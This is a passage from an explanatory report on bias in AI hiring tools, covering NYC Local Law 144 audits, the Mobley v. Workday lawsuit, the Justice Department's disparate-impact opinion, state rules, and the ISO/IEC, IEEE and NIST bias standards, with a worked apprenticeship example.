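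However, small effects add up when a system handles many applications. If an employer used GPT-3.5-turbo to screen 100,000 black applicants, about 2,100 of them would miss out on an interview because of a gap of 2.12 percentage points. Human recruiters have different prejudices, so an applicant rejected by one employer may do better with the next, but if many employers use the same model, the applicant can face the same bias each time.

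Names can also matter more in a ranking than in a series of separate decisions. *Token-Level Diagnostics for Name-Bias Audits in Late-Interaction Retrieval* (2026) describes a simulation in which researchers gave every candidate in a pool the same name, then replaced it with another. The top candidate changed in 17% of trials with 10 candidates and in 45.5% with 50. This shows that an irrelevant detail can determine who comes first among similar candidates. It is not evidence of favouritism towards a group, because everyone in the pool shared the name.

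Paired name tests can understate the harm because they leave out colleges, career breaks and other differences between real applicants. A gap in such a test does not measure how many people lose jobs. To find that out, an employer has to run the test with its own prompt, job descriptions and cut-off, then compare the selection rates of its real applicants by ethnicity, gender and age. New York City requires some of these comparisons. Applicants suing the software company Workday allege that its screening tools discriminated against them on all three grounds.

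## Hiring tools in US law: New York's audits and the Workday lawsuit

Surveys suggest that more than 80% of American employers use AI tools in hiring, but few applicants have sued over them. One likely reason, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026), is that many applicants do not know when an employer has used such software. In July 2023, New York City began enforcing Local Law 144, which requires employers to tell candidates about these tools and publish the results of a yearly test of how they treat each sex and ethnic group.

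### What New York City requires

Local Law 144 applies to software that uses machine learning, statistics or similar methods to give a score, classification or recommendation, and that "substantially" assists or replaces human judgement in hiring or promotion. The city's rules limit "substantially" to cases where an employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other evidence. If a recruiter gives the score and the interview equal weight, the employer needs no audit.

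DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* summarises the main duties: an independent audit every year, publication of the results and notice to candidates. The auditor must not have helped to develop, sell or use the tool, and must not have a financial interest in the employer or the vendor.

If the tool gives a yes or no, the auditor divides each group's selection rate by the highest rate of any group, as under the four-fifths rule. If it gives a score, the auditor calculates each group's scoring rate, which is the share of its members who scored above the median for everyone in the data. A group's impact ratio is then its scoring rate divided by the highest scoring rate of any group. The auditor does this for men and women, for each ethnic group and for combinations such as Hispanic women.

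The employer then posts the rates and ratios on its website, with the date of the audit, the source of the data, the number of applicants in each group and the number whose group is unknown. It must notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before it uses the tool on them.

Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. *Local Law 144 Statistics*, a guide from an audit vendor, describes ratios below 0.80 as a sign of potential adverse impact, but an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.5 still complies with the law. The law also doesn't require a test for age, so an employer could use a tool that rejects everyone over 50 and still publish perfect ratios.

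The method for scores can hide a large gap among the top candidates, from whom employers usually choose. Suppose a tool scores 100 men and 100 women as follows.

| Score | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| 90 or more | 20 | 8 |
| 70 to 89 | 32 | 40 |
| Below 70 | 48 | 52 |

Half of the 200 candidates scored 70 or more, so the auditor counts 52 men and 48 women as above the median. The impact ratio for women is 48/52, or 0.92. But if the employer interviews only people who scored at least 90, it invites 20% of the men and 8% of the women, and the ratio falls to 0.40. The auditor would have found this gap by using the employer's real cut-off instead of the median.

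Pooled data can also hide a gap. The rules let several employers rely on one audit that combines their records. If one employer selects 40% of men and 20% of women, and another with the same number of applicants selects 20% of men and 40% of women, the combined ratio is 1.

### Few published audits and weak enforcement

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 that had posted an audit and 13 that had posted a notice to candidates. The other employers had not necessarily broken the law, since some may have used no automated hiring tool and others may have decided that theirs did not "substantially" assist a decision. Employers make that judgement themselves and need not announce it, so an outsider cannot tell an exempt employer from one that ignores the law.

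The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined the city's enforcement of Local Law 144 from July 2023 to June 2025 and published the results in December 2025. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had found one problem among 32 companies. The Comptroller's staff found 17 possible violations that the department had missed, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised both the handling of complaints and the accuracy of the department's reviews, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department agreed to adopt most of the 13 recommendations.

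More inspections would help only partly, because employers have an incentive not to publish audits. Penalties start at $500 and can reach $1,500 a day for continuing violations. An employer that used an unaudited tool on 250 days could owe as much as $375,000, but only if the city found out. Publishing a poor ratio, on the other hand, would give evidence to every rejected applicant. Nor can the city rely on complaints, since candidates who never receive a notice have no reason to complain.

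### The claims against Workday

The largest American lawsuit over hiring software began in February 2023, when Derek Mobley, a black man over 40 with a disability, sued Workday. The company sells software for managing staff and recruitment. Mobley says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's screening tools and that all of them rejected him. He and the plaintiffs who later joined him allege that the tools disadvantage black applicants, women, people over 40 and people with disabilities.

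Candidate Skills Match, the tool that features most in the case, compares the skills in a job posting with those in an application and rates the match as strong, good, fair or low. The plaintiffs also challenge Spotlight, which measures how well an application fits a vacancy, and Fetch, which finds past applicants for recruiters.

Columbus' BIN 1230 (2026) reports in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate* that the plaintiffs accuse Workday of training its AI on information about employers' existing staff, which Workday denies. If they are right, the tools could be predicting the wrong thing, as the health-care score did when it predicted cost. An employer wants to know who will do the job well, but a model trained on current employees learns to pick out applicants who resemble them. At a company with mostly young staff, it could learn to prefer recent graduates.

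The plaintiffs also point to proxies. Mobley's résumé lists Morehouse College, a historically black college, and gaps in employment can indicate illness. Workday told HR Dive (2026) that its tools are "not trained to use — or even identify" race, age or disability. That is a good answer to a claim of direct discrimination but a weak one to disparate impact, because a model can disadvantage a group through other inputs, as Amsterdam's welfare model did without using nationality or gender.

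Mobley's long run of rejections is weak evidence of discrimination by itself. The plaintiffs cite testimony that people submitted more than 356 million applications through Workday's recruiting software in 2024 and received more than 27 million job offers, about one offer for every 13 applications. If every application independently had that chance, about one person in 2,700 would fail 100 times in a row. For someone with a 2% chance each time, the probability of 100 straight failures would be 13%. Among millions of applicants, many will have such a record without any discrimination. Mobley also says some rejections came within hours, which suggests automatic screening, but employers can reject people just as quickly with their own rules, such as requiring a licence.

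### When a vendor counts as an employer's agent

Federal discrimination laws mainly regulate employers, and Workday did not employ or reject the applicants in this case. But the laws also count an employer's agents as employers. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin of the federal court in San Francisco allowed the claims to proceed on the theory that Workday was its customers' agent, because they had allegedly handed it part of their traditional role in choosing and rejecting applicants. According to Workforce Bulletin, she rejected the argument that Workday was an "employment agency". She also dismissed the claim that Workday meant to discriminate, leaving the disparate impact claim.

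The agent theory depends on how much the software decides. In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* (2025), the US District Court for the Northern District of California gave the example of an employer that sorts people by age in a spreadsheet and refuses to interview anyone above a cut-off. The spreadsheet's maker would not be liable, because the spreadsheet only carried out the employer's rule. Workday may be liable if its software makes its own recommendations.

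iTutorGroup, which hired tutors in the United States to teach English to students in China, was close to the spreadsheet example. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law, alleged that the company had programmed its application software to reject women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over. It said that more than 200 qualified people lost the chance of a job. One applicant discovered the rule by applying twice with different dates of birth and receiving an interview only as the younger person. The company settled in 2023 for $365,000 and denied wrongdoing.

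An explicit cut-off like this is direct discrimination, and a copy of the rule is enough to prove it. The Workday plaintiffs have no such rule, so they need statistics on how the software rated people of different ages, ethnicities and genders, which are much harder to obtain.

### Applicants over 40

In May 2025, Lin let the age claim proceed as a collective action, which people with similar claims can choose to join. It covers people aged 40 or over who have applied for jobs since 24 September 2020 and were "denied employment recommendations". Under the order, this means that Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened the application, the result was something other than a recommendation to hire, and either the employer received that result or the software rejected the applicant automatically.

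Workday objected that it made no recommendations, that customers could switch off the AI features and that applicants differed too much to share a case. Lin replied that everyone in the group raised the same central question of whether the AI had a disparate impact on people over 40. Applicants did not have to show that they would have got the job, because having to compete on unequal terms is itself an injury. She was deciding only whether to notify others about the case and let them join. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) calls the test for this a "low bar". More than 15,000 people have since joined.

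Workday then argued that job applicants could not bring disparate-impact claims under the Age Discrimination in Employment Act. The relevant clause mentions "employees" but not applicants, Congress had failed to pass amendments that would have added them, and two federal appeals courts, whose rulings do not bind judges in California, had sided with employers on the point. Lin rejected the argument in March 2026, citing earlier decisions in her own district and the EEOC's long-standing view. In July, she refused to let Workday appeal immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. If a higher court disagrees with her March ruling, the largest part of the case could fail even if the software is biased.

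Plaintiffs who allege age discrimination also have weaker legal protection than those who allege race or sex discrimination. An employer can defend a practice that disadvantages older people by showing that it was based on a reasonable factor other than age, but does not have to show that the practice was necessary for the business.

### What the plaintiffs still have to prove

On 14 September 2026, the plaintiffs asked Lin to certify nationwide classes. Unlike a collective, a class normally includes everyone who fits its definition unless they opt out. Workday opposed the request on 10 November and asked her to break up the age collective. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues that two companies built the three tools and trained them on different data, that each customer decides whether and how to use them, and that recruiters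 make the final decisions. Workday also says there is no evidence that its AI scored the great majority of the people who joined the collective.

Workday and its customers hold most of the records that could settle this last point. At the 2025 hearing, the company acknowledged that it could see which customers had enabled AI features and could look up a person's skills-match score with the customer's consent. A lack of evidence may therefore mean that the software never scored these people, or only that the plaintiffs have not obtained the records. The plaintiffs' lawyers may be partly responsible. In January 2026, Lin questioned whether they could handle a class action and said the evidence indicated they had been "asleep at the wheel".

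Workday also points out that the plaintiffs report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had enabled one of the tools and from nearly 500 that had not. This weakens the claim that the software explains their failures, but it does not disprove bias. If employers without the tools invited 8% of older applicants to interviews and employers with them invited 5%, most older applicants would be rejected or hear nothing in both cases, even though the employers with the tools invited over a third fewer. Detecting such a difference would require comparing success rates across large numbers of similar applications.

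Those rates would have to compare people who applied for the same kinds of job. The invented figures below show what can happen otherwise.

| | Under 40: applicants | Under 40: rated "strong" | Over 40: applicants | Over 40: rated "strong" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junior jobs | 800 | 240 (30%) | 200 | 60 (30%) |
| Senior jobs | 200 | 20 (10%) | 800 | 80 (10%) |
| All jobs | 1,000 | 260 (26%) | 1,000 | 140 (14%) |

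Older applicants have an impact ratio of 0.54 across all jobs, even though the tool rates both age groups equally within each type of job. This is because older people apply more often for senior jobs, where strong ratings are rarer. This difference gives some support to Workday's insistence on examining jobs one by one. But a statistician can compare the groups within each job and then combine the results, without thousands of separate trials.

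The plaintiffs have not made this comparison for age. According to Workday, the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data did not include it, and declined to give an opinion on causation. In 2025, Lin suggested estimating age from graduation years or work experience. A model could discriminate through these same proxies, and the plaintiffs could use them as evidence if they were able to match them to the software's ratings.

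Workday may already have some evidence of whether its products are biased. It says it tests them rigorously to make sure they do not harm protected groups. But in June 2026 a judge ruled that attorney-client privilege protects its bias-testing data, so the plaintiffs cannot check that claim. Companies have good reason to let their lawyers run such tests, since they might otherwise avoid testing for fear of creating evidence against themselves. But privilege also prevents outsiders from judging whether the tests were any good.

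Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. No court has yet found that Workday's software discriminated against anyone.

### The Justice Department's opinion on disparate impact

The EEOC supported Mobley's theory in 2024, but federal policy has since reversed. In January 2025, the agency removed online guidance on how employers could test software for adverse impact. Executive Order 14281, which President Trump signed that April, opposes disparate-impact liability in employment as well as lending. In September, the EEOC told its staff to close complaints that rested on disparate impact alone.

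The Justice Department went further on 9 June 2026, when its Office of Legal Counsel concluded in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) that the EEOC's disparate-impact guidelines are unconstitutional. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans employment discrimination based on race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The guidelines, which four federal agencies adopted in 1978, treat a hiring practice with an adverse impact as discrimination unless the employer has validated it, for example by showing that test scores predict job performance. They also contain the four-fifths rule.

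The office's central argument is that an employer that could be liable for unequal results will be tempted to choose people by race to avoid them. New Haven, Connecticut, for example, threw out the results of a fire department promotion exam because white firefighters had done better than others. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled that this was itself illegal discrimination. The Constitution forbids the government to discriminate by race, and the office reasons that the government cannot pressure private employers into doing it either. It considers this pressure pervasive because almost every job requirement affects some group more than another.

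The office does not call Title VII itself unconstitutional. It argues that disparate-impact claims are lawful only as a means of uncovering hidden intent, and it sets three conditions for them:

1. An employer can justify a practice by showing that it is a rational or helpful way to serve a valid business purpose. Aptitude tests, degree requirements and background checks are presumed to be related to the job.
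2. The applicant must prove that the particular practice caused the disparity, and not some other practice or an outside factor.
3. The applicant must identify an alternative that causes less disparity and works equally well, taking cost into account. If its cost or effectiveness is reasonably debatable, the employer's judgement prevails.

Suppose a tool recommends 40% of white applicants and 20% of black applicants, an impact ratio of 0.5. The 1978 guidelines would require the employer to produce evidence that the tool's ratings are valid for the job, but under the office's reading, matching résumés to a list of skills would probably count as job-related without a study. An applicant would have to separate the tool's effect from the recruiters' and find a fairer tool that predicted performance just as well. Upstart's monitor could not get the lender to agree that a slightly less accurate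 model was good enough, even with access to its data, and a rejected applicant would start with far less information than the monitor had.

The office also objects to the burden on employers. It counts 34 "essential" items that an employer must document for one kind of validation study, and 19 to 25 for the others. This practical complaint is fair, and it would justify simpler rules even if disparate-impact liability were plainly constitutional.

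### Objections to the opinion

Supporters of disparate-impact liability can rely first on *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, in which the Supreme Court ruled against an employer even though the lower courts had found no intent to discriminate. The Justice Department's lawyers answer that the company probably did intend to discriminate, since it had segregated its jobs by race and introduced a new test on the day Title VII took effect. They may be right, but the Court said that a lack of discriminatory intent did not make the company's requirements lawful.

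The statute is a bigger problem for the office. In *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989), the Supreme Court made disparate-impact claims harder to win. Congress responded in 1991 by writing such claims into Title VII. An employer must now show that the practice relates to the job and is "consistent with business necessity", a phrase that is hard to read as merely helpful. The amended law also says that courts should judge alternative practices by the law as it stood on 4 June 1989, the day before *Wards Cove*. Yet the office relies partly on *Wards Cove* to require that an alternative be equally effective, and it adds the words "an equally effective" in square brackets when it quotes the statute on this point.

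The argument about quotas is open to dispute as well. An employer can often reduce a disparity by dropping, for applicants of every race, a requirement that does not help it choose good staff. The office anticipates this reply, arguing that even a race-neutral change is intentional discrimination if the employer's purpose is to alter the racial balance. This is in tension with its own third condition, under which refusing an equally good alternative with a smaller disparity suggests a discriminatory motive. An employer that adopts the alternative because of the smaller disparity might also be accused of discrimination. Developers who adjust a model to improve its impact ratios face the same risk.

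The office has firmer support in recent case law. In 2015, the Supreme Court accepted disparate-impact claims in housing but warned that liability based on statistics alone would raise serious constitutional questions. In *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), the Court limited a comparable part of the Voting Rights Act to circumstances that strongly suggest intentional discrimination. The office's opinion is a strained reading of the 1991 amendments, but it may be a good prediction of how the current Court would rule.

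### What remains of federal law

The opinion guides federal agencies but does not bind courts. Applicants can still sue employers under Title VII's disparate-impact provisions, which remain in the statute. The office accepts that statistics can help prove intentional discrimination. It does not address the age discrimination law, because classifications by age are less suspect under the Constitution than those by race. The Workday plaintiffs' age claim is therefore less vulnerable to the opinion's reasoning than their race and sex claims.

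White and male applicants can use the same provisions. The office argues that disparate-impact law, to the extent that it is valid, protects majorities and minorities equally. An employer whose language model favours black or female candidates, as some models did in the résumé experiments, could therefore be sued by white or male applicants.

The 1978 guidelines were still in effect when the office wrote its opinion. By October 2026, the EEOC had asked the White House to review a proposal to withdraw them, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. If the EEOC withdraws them, the four-fifths rule will lose its official standing with the agency, but employers and courts can still use the calculation.

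In December 2026, the EEOC voted 2–1 to stop collecting companies' reports on their workers' race and sex (Hsu, 2026, *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race and sex*). The agency had used these reports for six decades to look for signs of discrimination. They counted employees, not applicants, so nobody could use them to calculate a hiring tool's impact ratio. But they could show that a company employed far fewer women or black people than similar firms, which might prompt a closer look at how it hired. The vote also creates a small problem for New York, because Local Law 144 defines its sex and ethnic categories by reference to the federal report.

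### State rules

Amendments to the Illinois Human Rights Act that took effect on 1 January 2026 require employers to give notice when they use AI in employment decisions and prohibit discriminatory uses (Washington Legal Foundation, 2026). The ban covers discriminatory effects as well as intent, and it specifically forbids using postcodes as a proxy for a protected attribute. Unlike New York City's audit law, the Illinois law covers age, but it does not require employers to publish an audit.

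California's employment discrimination rules have expressly covered automated decision systems since October 2025. Employers must keep the relevant records for four years. The rules don't require testing for bias, but a court can consider whether an employer tested, how well, and how the employer responded to the results. Employers therefore have a reason to test, though the rules don't specify which measure of bias to use.

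Colorado passed a broader law in 2024 and later postponed it to the end of June 2026. In March 2026, HR Dive wrote that the law would require employers using high-risk AI systems to take "reasonable care" to protect people from discrimination. Connecticut has also passed a broad AI law, SB5, which the National Law Review (2026) lists among recent developments for employers.

California's law could also protect applicants elsewhere. Workday argued that the law did not cover people outside California who applied for jobs outside the state. On 22 June 2026, Lin rejected this argument because Workday had allegedly taken part in the discrimination from its California headquarters. She dismissed a claim on behalf of Asian American applicants on procedural grounds but let the other California claims continue. If higher courts agree with her, a rejected applicant in a state with weaker protections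 could still sue a California-based vendor under California law, whatever happens to disparate-impact claims under Title VII.

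## International standards for treating bias: ISO/IEC, IEEE and NIST

California's employment rules let a court consider how well an employer tested its software for bias, but they do not specify how to test. Several organisations have published procedures that an employer could follow. Most of these are technical standards, which are documents that set out a method experts have agreed on.

### Who writes standards and how binding they are

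The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is a federation of national standards bodies, such as ANSI in the United States and BSI in Britain. It works on information technology with the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), and a joint subcommittee called SC 42 writes their documents on AI. National bodies send experts to the subcommittee and vote on its drafts.

ISO and IEC publish three main kinds of document. A technical report only gives information, such as a survey of current methods, so a company cannot comply with it. A technical specification contains requirements, but its subject is still developing or members are not ready to agree a full standard on it. An International Standard needs the broadest support. Two-thirds of the participating members who vote must approve it, and no more than a quarter of all votes may be against it. In specifications and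 standards, "shall" marks a requirement, "should" a recommendation and "can" a possibility.

These documents are voluntary unless a law refers to them or a customer writes them into a contract. Harmonised European standards are a separate category, and following them can give a company a presumption that it complies with EU law.

SC 42 has produced a technical report on bias, TR 24027, and a technical specification, TS 12791. It wrote the specification with the European standards committee on AI. National bodies voted on the final draft between June and September 2024, and ISO published the specification at the end of October.

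### TR 24027: a definition of bias but not of fairness

The ISO/IEC technical report *Bias in AI systems and AI aided decision making* (2021) defines bias as a "systematic difference in treatment of certain objects, people, or groups". Treatment includes perceiving, representing, predicting and deciding. By this definition, every classifier is biased, because it labels some cases differently from others. A bank that refuses loans to people who are unlikely to repay is also biased in this sense.

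Developers should treat "unwanted" bias, which the report's introduction describes as bias that the system's objectives do not include. This definition suits accidental bias but does not cover deliberate discrimination well. For example, the tutoring company iTutorGroup allegedly programmed its software to reject older applicants. That bias would be part of the system's objectives, and therefore not "unwanted", but a court would still call it discrimination.

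ISO/IEC uses "fairness" for a system's effect on society and declines to define it, because views of what is fair vary with culture, generation and political opinion. Fairness and bias are separate ideas. For example, a university that hires mostly people with relevant qualifications is biased but can be fair, provided it does not judge qualifications in a discriminatory way. An employer that rejects every candidate is unbiased, but qualified candidates would consider it unfair.

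The report sorts the sources of unwanted bias into three groups, and Smith (2023), in *Operationalising AI bias standards*, a presentation by a delegate to the committees, counts 23 types among them:

- **Human bias** affects how people judge information. One type is automation bias, the tendency to follow a computer's suggestion even when other information correctly contradicts it.
- **Data bias** includes unrepresentative samples, faulty labels and missing features. It also includes Simpson's paradox, in which a gap between groups appears in combined data but disappears within each category, as it can when older people apply for more competitive jobs.
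- **Engineering bias** comes from decisions about the model, such as which features to use, which algorithm to train and how to set it up.

Human bias often causes the other two. A manager who believes that carers lack commitment may ask for a tool that rewards continuous service, and the tool will give lower scores to people who took time off to look after children. But a faulty sensor can bias data without any human prejudice. ISO/IEC notes that a system is likely to have several sources of bias and that a search for one is unlikely to reveal the rest.

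The report names four measures for comparing groups. Demographic parity means equal selection rates, equality of opportunity means equal true positive rates, predictive equality means equal false positive rates, and equalized odds means both the true positive and false positive rates are equal. The report has no separate headings for calibration or precision, although Northpointe based its defence of COMPAS on precision. These measures usually conflict, so a developer who reads the report still has to choose among them.

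### What TS 12791 requires and what it recommends

The specification, ISO/IEC's *Treatment of unwanted bias in classification and regression machine learning tasks* (2024), uses this vocabulary to set out tasks for treating bias. It covers systems that sort cases into categories (classification) or predict a number (regression). A language model performs classification when it answers "invite" or "reject", but not when it drafts a job advertisement. The table gives the main provisions from ISO/IEC's final draft of June 2024.

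| Stage | Required ("shall") | Recommended ("should") |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Identify the people affected, document where and on whom the system will operate, and set tolerances for errors before evaluating it | Include measures against bias in contracts with suppliers |
| Data | Document and evaluate bias in the sources and collection of data, and use representative test data | Obtain details of where, and in what working conditions, people labelled the data |
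| Design | Give reasons for the input features, consider proxies, and consider adjusting biased training data | Check the labels, for example by comparing several people's labels for the same case |
| Testing | Test the data, the model and the whole system, compare correctness between groups, and justify the choice of measures | Test with realistic users in realistic conditions |
| Operation | Keep suitable logs and follow a documented plan for keeping bias under control, with criteria for repeating the tests | Consider monitoring for bias, human oversight and redress |
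| Retirement | None | Keep records that would help to investigate past bias |

Many of the requirements concern what an organisation must document and consider. It must treat the risks it identifies, but it can choose how. If its training data are biased, it must consider adjusting them, but it can decide to do something else and still comply. Redress for people whom the system treated wrongly is only recommended.

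Other provisions are stricter and require suppliers of AI systems and of data to give buyers information that bears on bias. Suppliers that withhold any of this information must disclose how much and justify withholding it. Attorney-client privilege protects Workday's bias tests. A vendor following TS 12791 could still keep such tests private on legal grounds, but it would have to tell its customers that it was doing so.

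### The catalogue of techniques

The specification also lists optional methods for reducing bias. Methods for data include collecting more records, filtering out poor ones, repeating records from small groups (up-sampling) and using fewer from large groups (down-sampling). Developers can also build a test set with known biases to see how strongly the system reacts to them.

Most of the training methods have appeared in other settings, such as adding a disparity penalty to a credit model or training an adversary against it. Developers can also constrain the shape of a model. If a company's records contain a few women with excellent mathematics grades who happened to do badly, an unconstrained model might learn to mark women down for good grades. A monotonicity constraint prevents this by requiring that a higher grade never lower the score.

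Another suggestion is to choose by a lottery weighted by score, instead of always taking the top score. If two applicants score 0.51 and 0.49, and the difference comes only from their names, an employer that always takes the higher score chooses the first applicant every time. With the lottery, the first applicant wins 51% of the time. A small bias in the scores then has only a small effect on who is chosen, but the employer would have to explain to the rejected applicant why it used a lottery.

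The catalogue in the final draft says that raising a decision threshold tends to give more people a positive outcome. That is true of a risk score, where people above the threshold lose out, but false of a suitability score. An employer that raises its cut-off from 60 to 70 will invite fewer people. The draft also suggests "decoupled classifiers", a separate model for each group. In American lending or hiring, this could be disparate treatment for the same reason as separate cut-offs. The catalogue entry does not mention this risk, so a team has to find the problem earlier, when it lists its legal requirements.

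Companies that buy or download a pre-trained model and then adapt it can try to reduce bias, for example by training the model further on local data, filtering problematic output, or prompting it to avoid stereotypes. Prompting may be unreliable, because in Karvonen and Marks's hiring experiments, anti-bias instructions stopped working once the prompts contained realistic details about an employer.

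#### Training shared between several firms

Firms that cannot pool their records can use federated learning. Each firm trains the same model on its own records and sends only the resulting numerical settings to a coordinator, which combines them, often as an average weighted by the number of records each firm holds.

Suppose Firm A has 9,000 records, 450 of them on women, and Firm B has 1,000 records, 600 of them on women. An average weighted by size gives Firm B a weight of 10%, although it holds 57% of the records on women, so the shared model may learn little from Firm B's records on women. ISO/IEC therefore recommends combining the results in a way that accounts for how the data are distributed. It also recommends that all participants prepare their data in the same way, collect the same measurements and address bias both at each firm and in the combined model. The coordinator cannot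 inspect the records, so it depends on each firm to measure its own groups honestly.

### An example: choosing apprentices

A hypothetical engineering company wants software to recommend applicants for apprenticeships. It has records on 1,000 past apprentices, each with a manager's final rating of "good" or "poor". Only 100 were women, 120 were 25 or older when hired, and 12 were both. Among current applicants, 30% are women and 25% are aged 25 or older.

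**Planning.** The company must identify everyone the tool affects, including applicants it will reject and former apprentices whose records it will use. It must also document the intended conditions of use, such as which sites and trades the tool will serve. Before any test, it must set a numerical tolerance for differences between groups. The team decides that the share of suitable people the tool recommends may differ by at most 5 percentage points between men and women, and between younger and older applicants.

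TS 12791 does not prescribe that measure or the 5 points. It also requires the people involved in the decision to indicate whether they are satisfied with how the system operates, but does not specify what happens if they are not. A company following TS 12791 could therefore do what Amsterdam did when the Participation Council objected to its welfare model, and go ahead with a revised version.

Training data must be representative unless the algorithm is designed to cope with data that are not. Women make up 10% of these records but 30% of applicants, so the data are not representative. Up-sampling could raise the share to 30% by counting each woman's record almost four times. But the 12 older women would then become about 46 records of the same 12 people, so the model would learn nothing new about older women. Finding more records, perhaps from a training college, is better.

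Where appropriate, the company must also consider whether its labels are proxies for something that nobody can observe directly. A manager's rating, for example, is meant to measure ability but may also reflect whom the manager liked. The company could use results from the final trade examination instead. Either way, it has no ratings or examination results for people it never hired.

**Design.** The team must give reasons for every input. The year an applicant left school reveals their age and adds little, so the team removes it. Hours of workshop experience are harder to judge. They may predict who learns quickly, but young men have more of them, partly because adults encouraged them to take up certain hobbies and school subjects. The team must consider whether this input is a proxy but may then keep it, and does so for the first version.

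The model does not use sex or age, but the team must attach them to the records as separate information for testing. This duty applies to a group only if the company can identify its members from the data it has. The application form does not ask about ethnicity. The company must still consider ethnic minorities a group at risk, but it can satisfy this clause without collecting the data that would reveal a disparity.

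To test the tool, the team gives 400 current applicants a day of practical tasks, marked by assessors who do not see the tool's recommendations. The tasks produce results even for people managers would never have hired. Half of each group turn out to be suitable.

| | Men | Women | Under 25 | 25 or older |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 280 | 120 | 300 | 100 |
| Suitable | 140 | 60 | 150 | 50 |
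| Suitable and recommended | 112 | 36 | 118 | 30 |
| Unsuitable but recommended | 28 | 12 | 30 | 10 |
| Selection rate | 50% | 40% | 49% | 40% |
| True positive rate | 80% | 60% | 79% | 60% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |

The tool fails the company's own test because it misses 40% of suitable women but only 20% of suitable men. However, its false positive rates are equal, and its impact ratios of 0.80 for women and 0.81 for older applicants satisfy the four-fifths rule. A rival with the same software and results could have chosen either of these measures, recorded its reasons and accepted the tool. It would only have to explain the difference in correctness to the people concerned.

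The team switches to examination results, adds the college's records and drops workshop hours. It tests the new version on another 400 applicants with the same make-up. The tool now recommends 110 of the 140 suitable men (79%) and 46 of the 60 suitable women (77%), a gap of 2 percentage points.

With only 60 suitable women, the true gap could plausibly be as large as 15 points, despite this apparent success. To measure it to within 5 points, the company would need to test about 2,600 applicants. The final draft requires measurable criteria but sets no minimum sample size, so a small company can pass its own test by chance.

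The team must also test extreme cases in each group, such as a 55-year-old who spent 30 years in an office or a woman returning to work after eight years. Where appropriate, it must check with real recruiters whether the screen encourages them to follow the tool blindly.

For the operation stage, the company has to decide in advance which changes would trigger new tests, such as recruiting in another country or retraining the model. Retraining is particularly risky because next year's records will describe only people whom this year's tool helped to select, so the next model can learn the current tool's mistakes. Evaluating this feedback loop is one of the data tasks in the specification.

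### IEEE 7003 and the bias profile

The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional association, has a full standard on algorithmic bias, IEEE 7003-2024. It approved the standard in December 2024 and published it in January 2025 (IEEE, 2025), after what Horizon's *IEEE P70003 Standard on Algorithmic Bias is published!* describes as a seven-year journey.

The standard centres on a "bias profile", a record that developers keep as they build the system. IEEE's working group distinguishes the productive bias that a system needs to make recommendations from harmful bias that adds to systemic inequality. In the apprenticeship case, developers might list workshop experience in the profile as an intended preference, note that men have more of it and that there are only 12 records for women over 25, and describe what they did about each issue.

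The standard also covers how to select data for checking bias and the limits within which a system is valid. The company would have to tell its recruiters, for instance, that it had tested the tool for engineering trades but not for catering. Users also need to know how to interpret the results. A recruiter might take a low score as proof that an applicant would make a poor apprentice, when the score reflects only a correlation in past records.

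DLA Piper (2025), a law firm that sells advice on the standard, says the work consists of identifying stakeholders, documenting bias, improving the quality and representation of data, and monitoring and retraining the system. Monitoring is needed because of drift, which takes two forms. The data the model receives may change, for example if schools close their workshops and fewer applicants have workshop experience. The same data may also predict less about performance, for example if the company replaces its hand-operated lathes with computer-controlled machines and workshop experience becomes less relevant. Either change could widen a gap between groups even if nobody changed the model.

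The IEEE bias profile and the paperwork for TS 12791 would contain much of the same information, but the profile keeps it in one place. This makes it easier for a new member of staff or an auditor to follow a decision from start to finish.

### NIST's wider view of bias

In March 2022 NIST, the US government laboratory that tests face recognition software, published *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues, 2022), a guide usually known as SP 1270. It divides bias into three categories. Systemic bias comes from the practices of institutions, statistical bias from data and models, and human bias from people's judgement. The guide offers advice and is not a standard.

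NIST's main addition is its emphasis on institutions. The agency recommended looking beyond data and software to the social factors that influence how people develop technology. Suppose the engineering company has always advertised its apprenticeships through boys' football clubs. This systemic bias produces a statistical bias, because the records contain too few women. A manager who expects women to leave early adds human bias. Adjusting the model may correct its scores for the women who apply, but it won't help those who never saw the advertisement.

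NIST's *AI Research* (2020, later updated), a web page on harmful bias, calls SP 1270 "a first step forward". Schwartz told FedScoop that NIST would keep looking for governance practices "that can eventually become a standard". NIST's *Now Available* describes a planned laboratory project to develop ways to test systems for bias in the context where they are used.

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) is a broader voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI. In July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove the framework's references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. NIST says it is revising the framework.

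The instruction concerned the framework and did not mention SP 1270, and the guide's web page carried no notice of withdrawal in May 2026. American companies can therefore still use the guide, though NIST advises reading it together with its later series of AI publications. It is uncertain how much advice on bias the revised framework will keep.

### Do the standards work?

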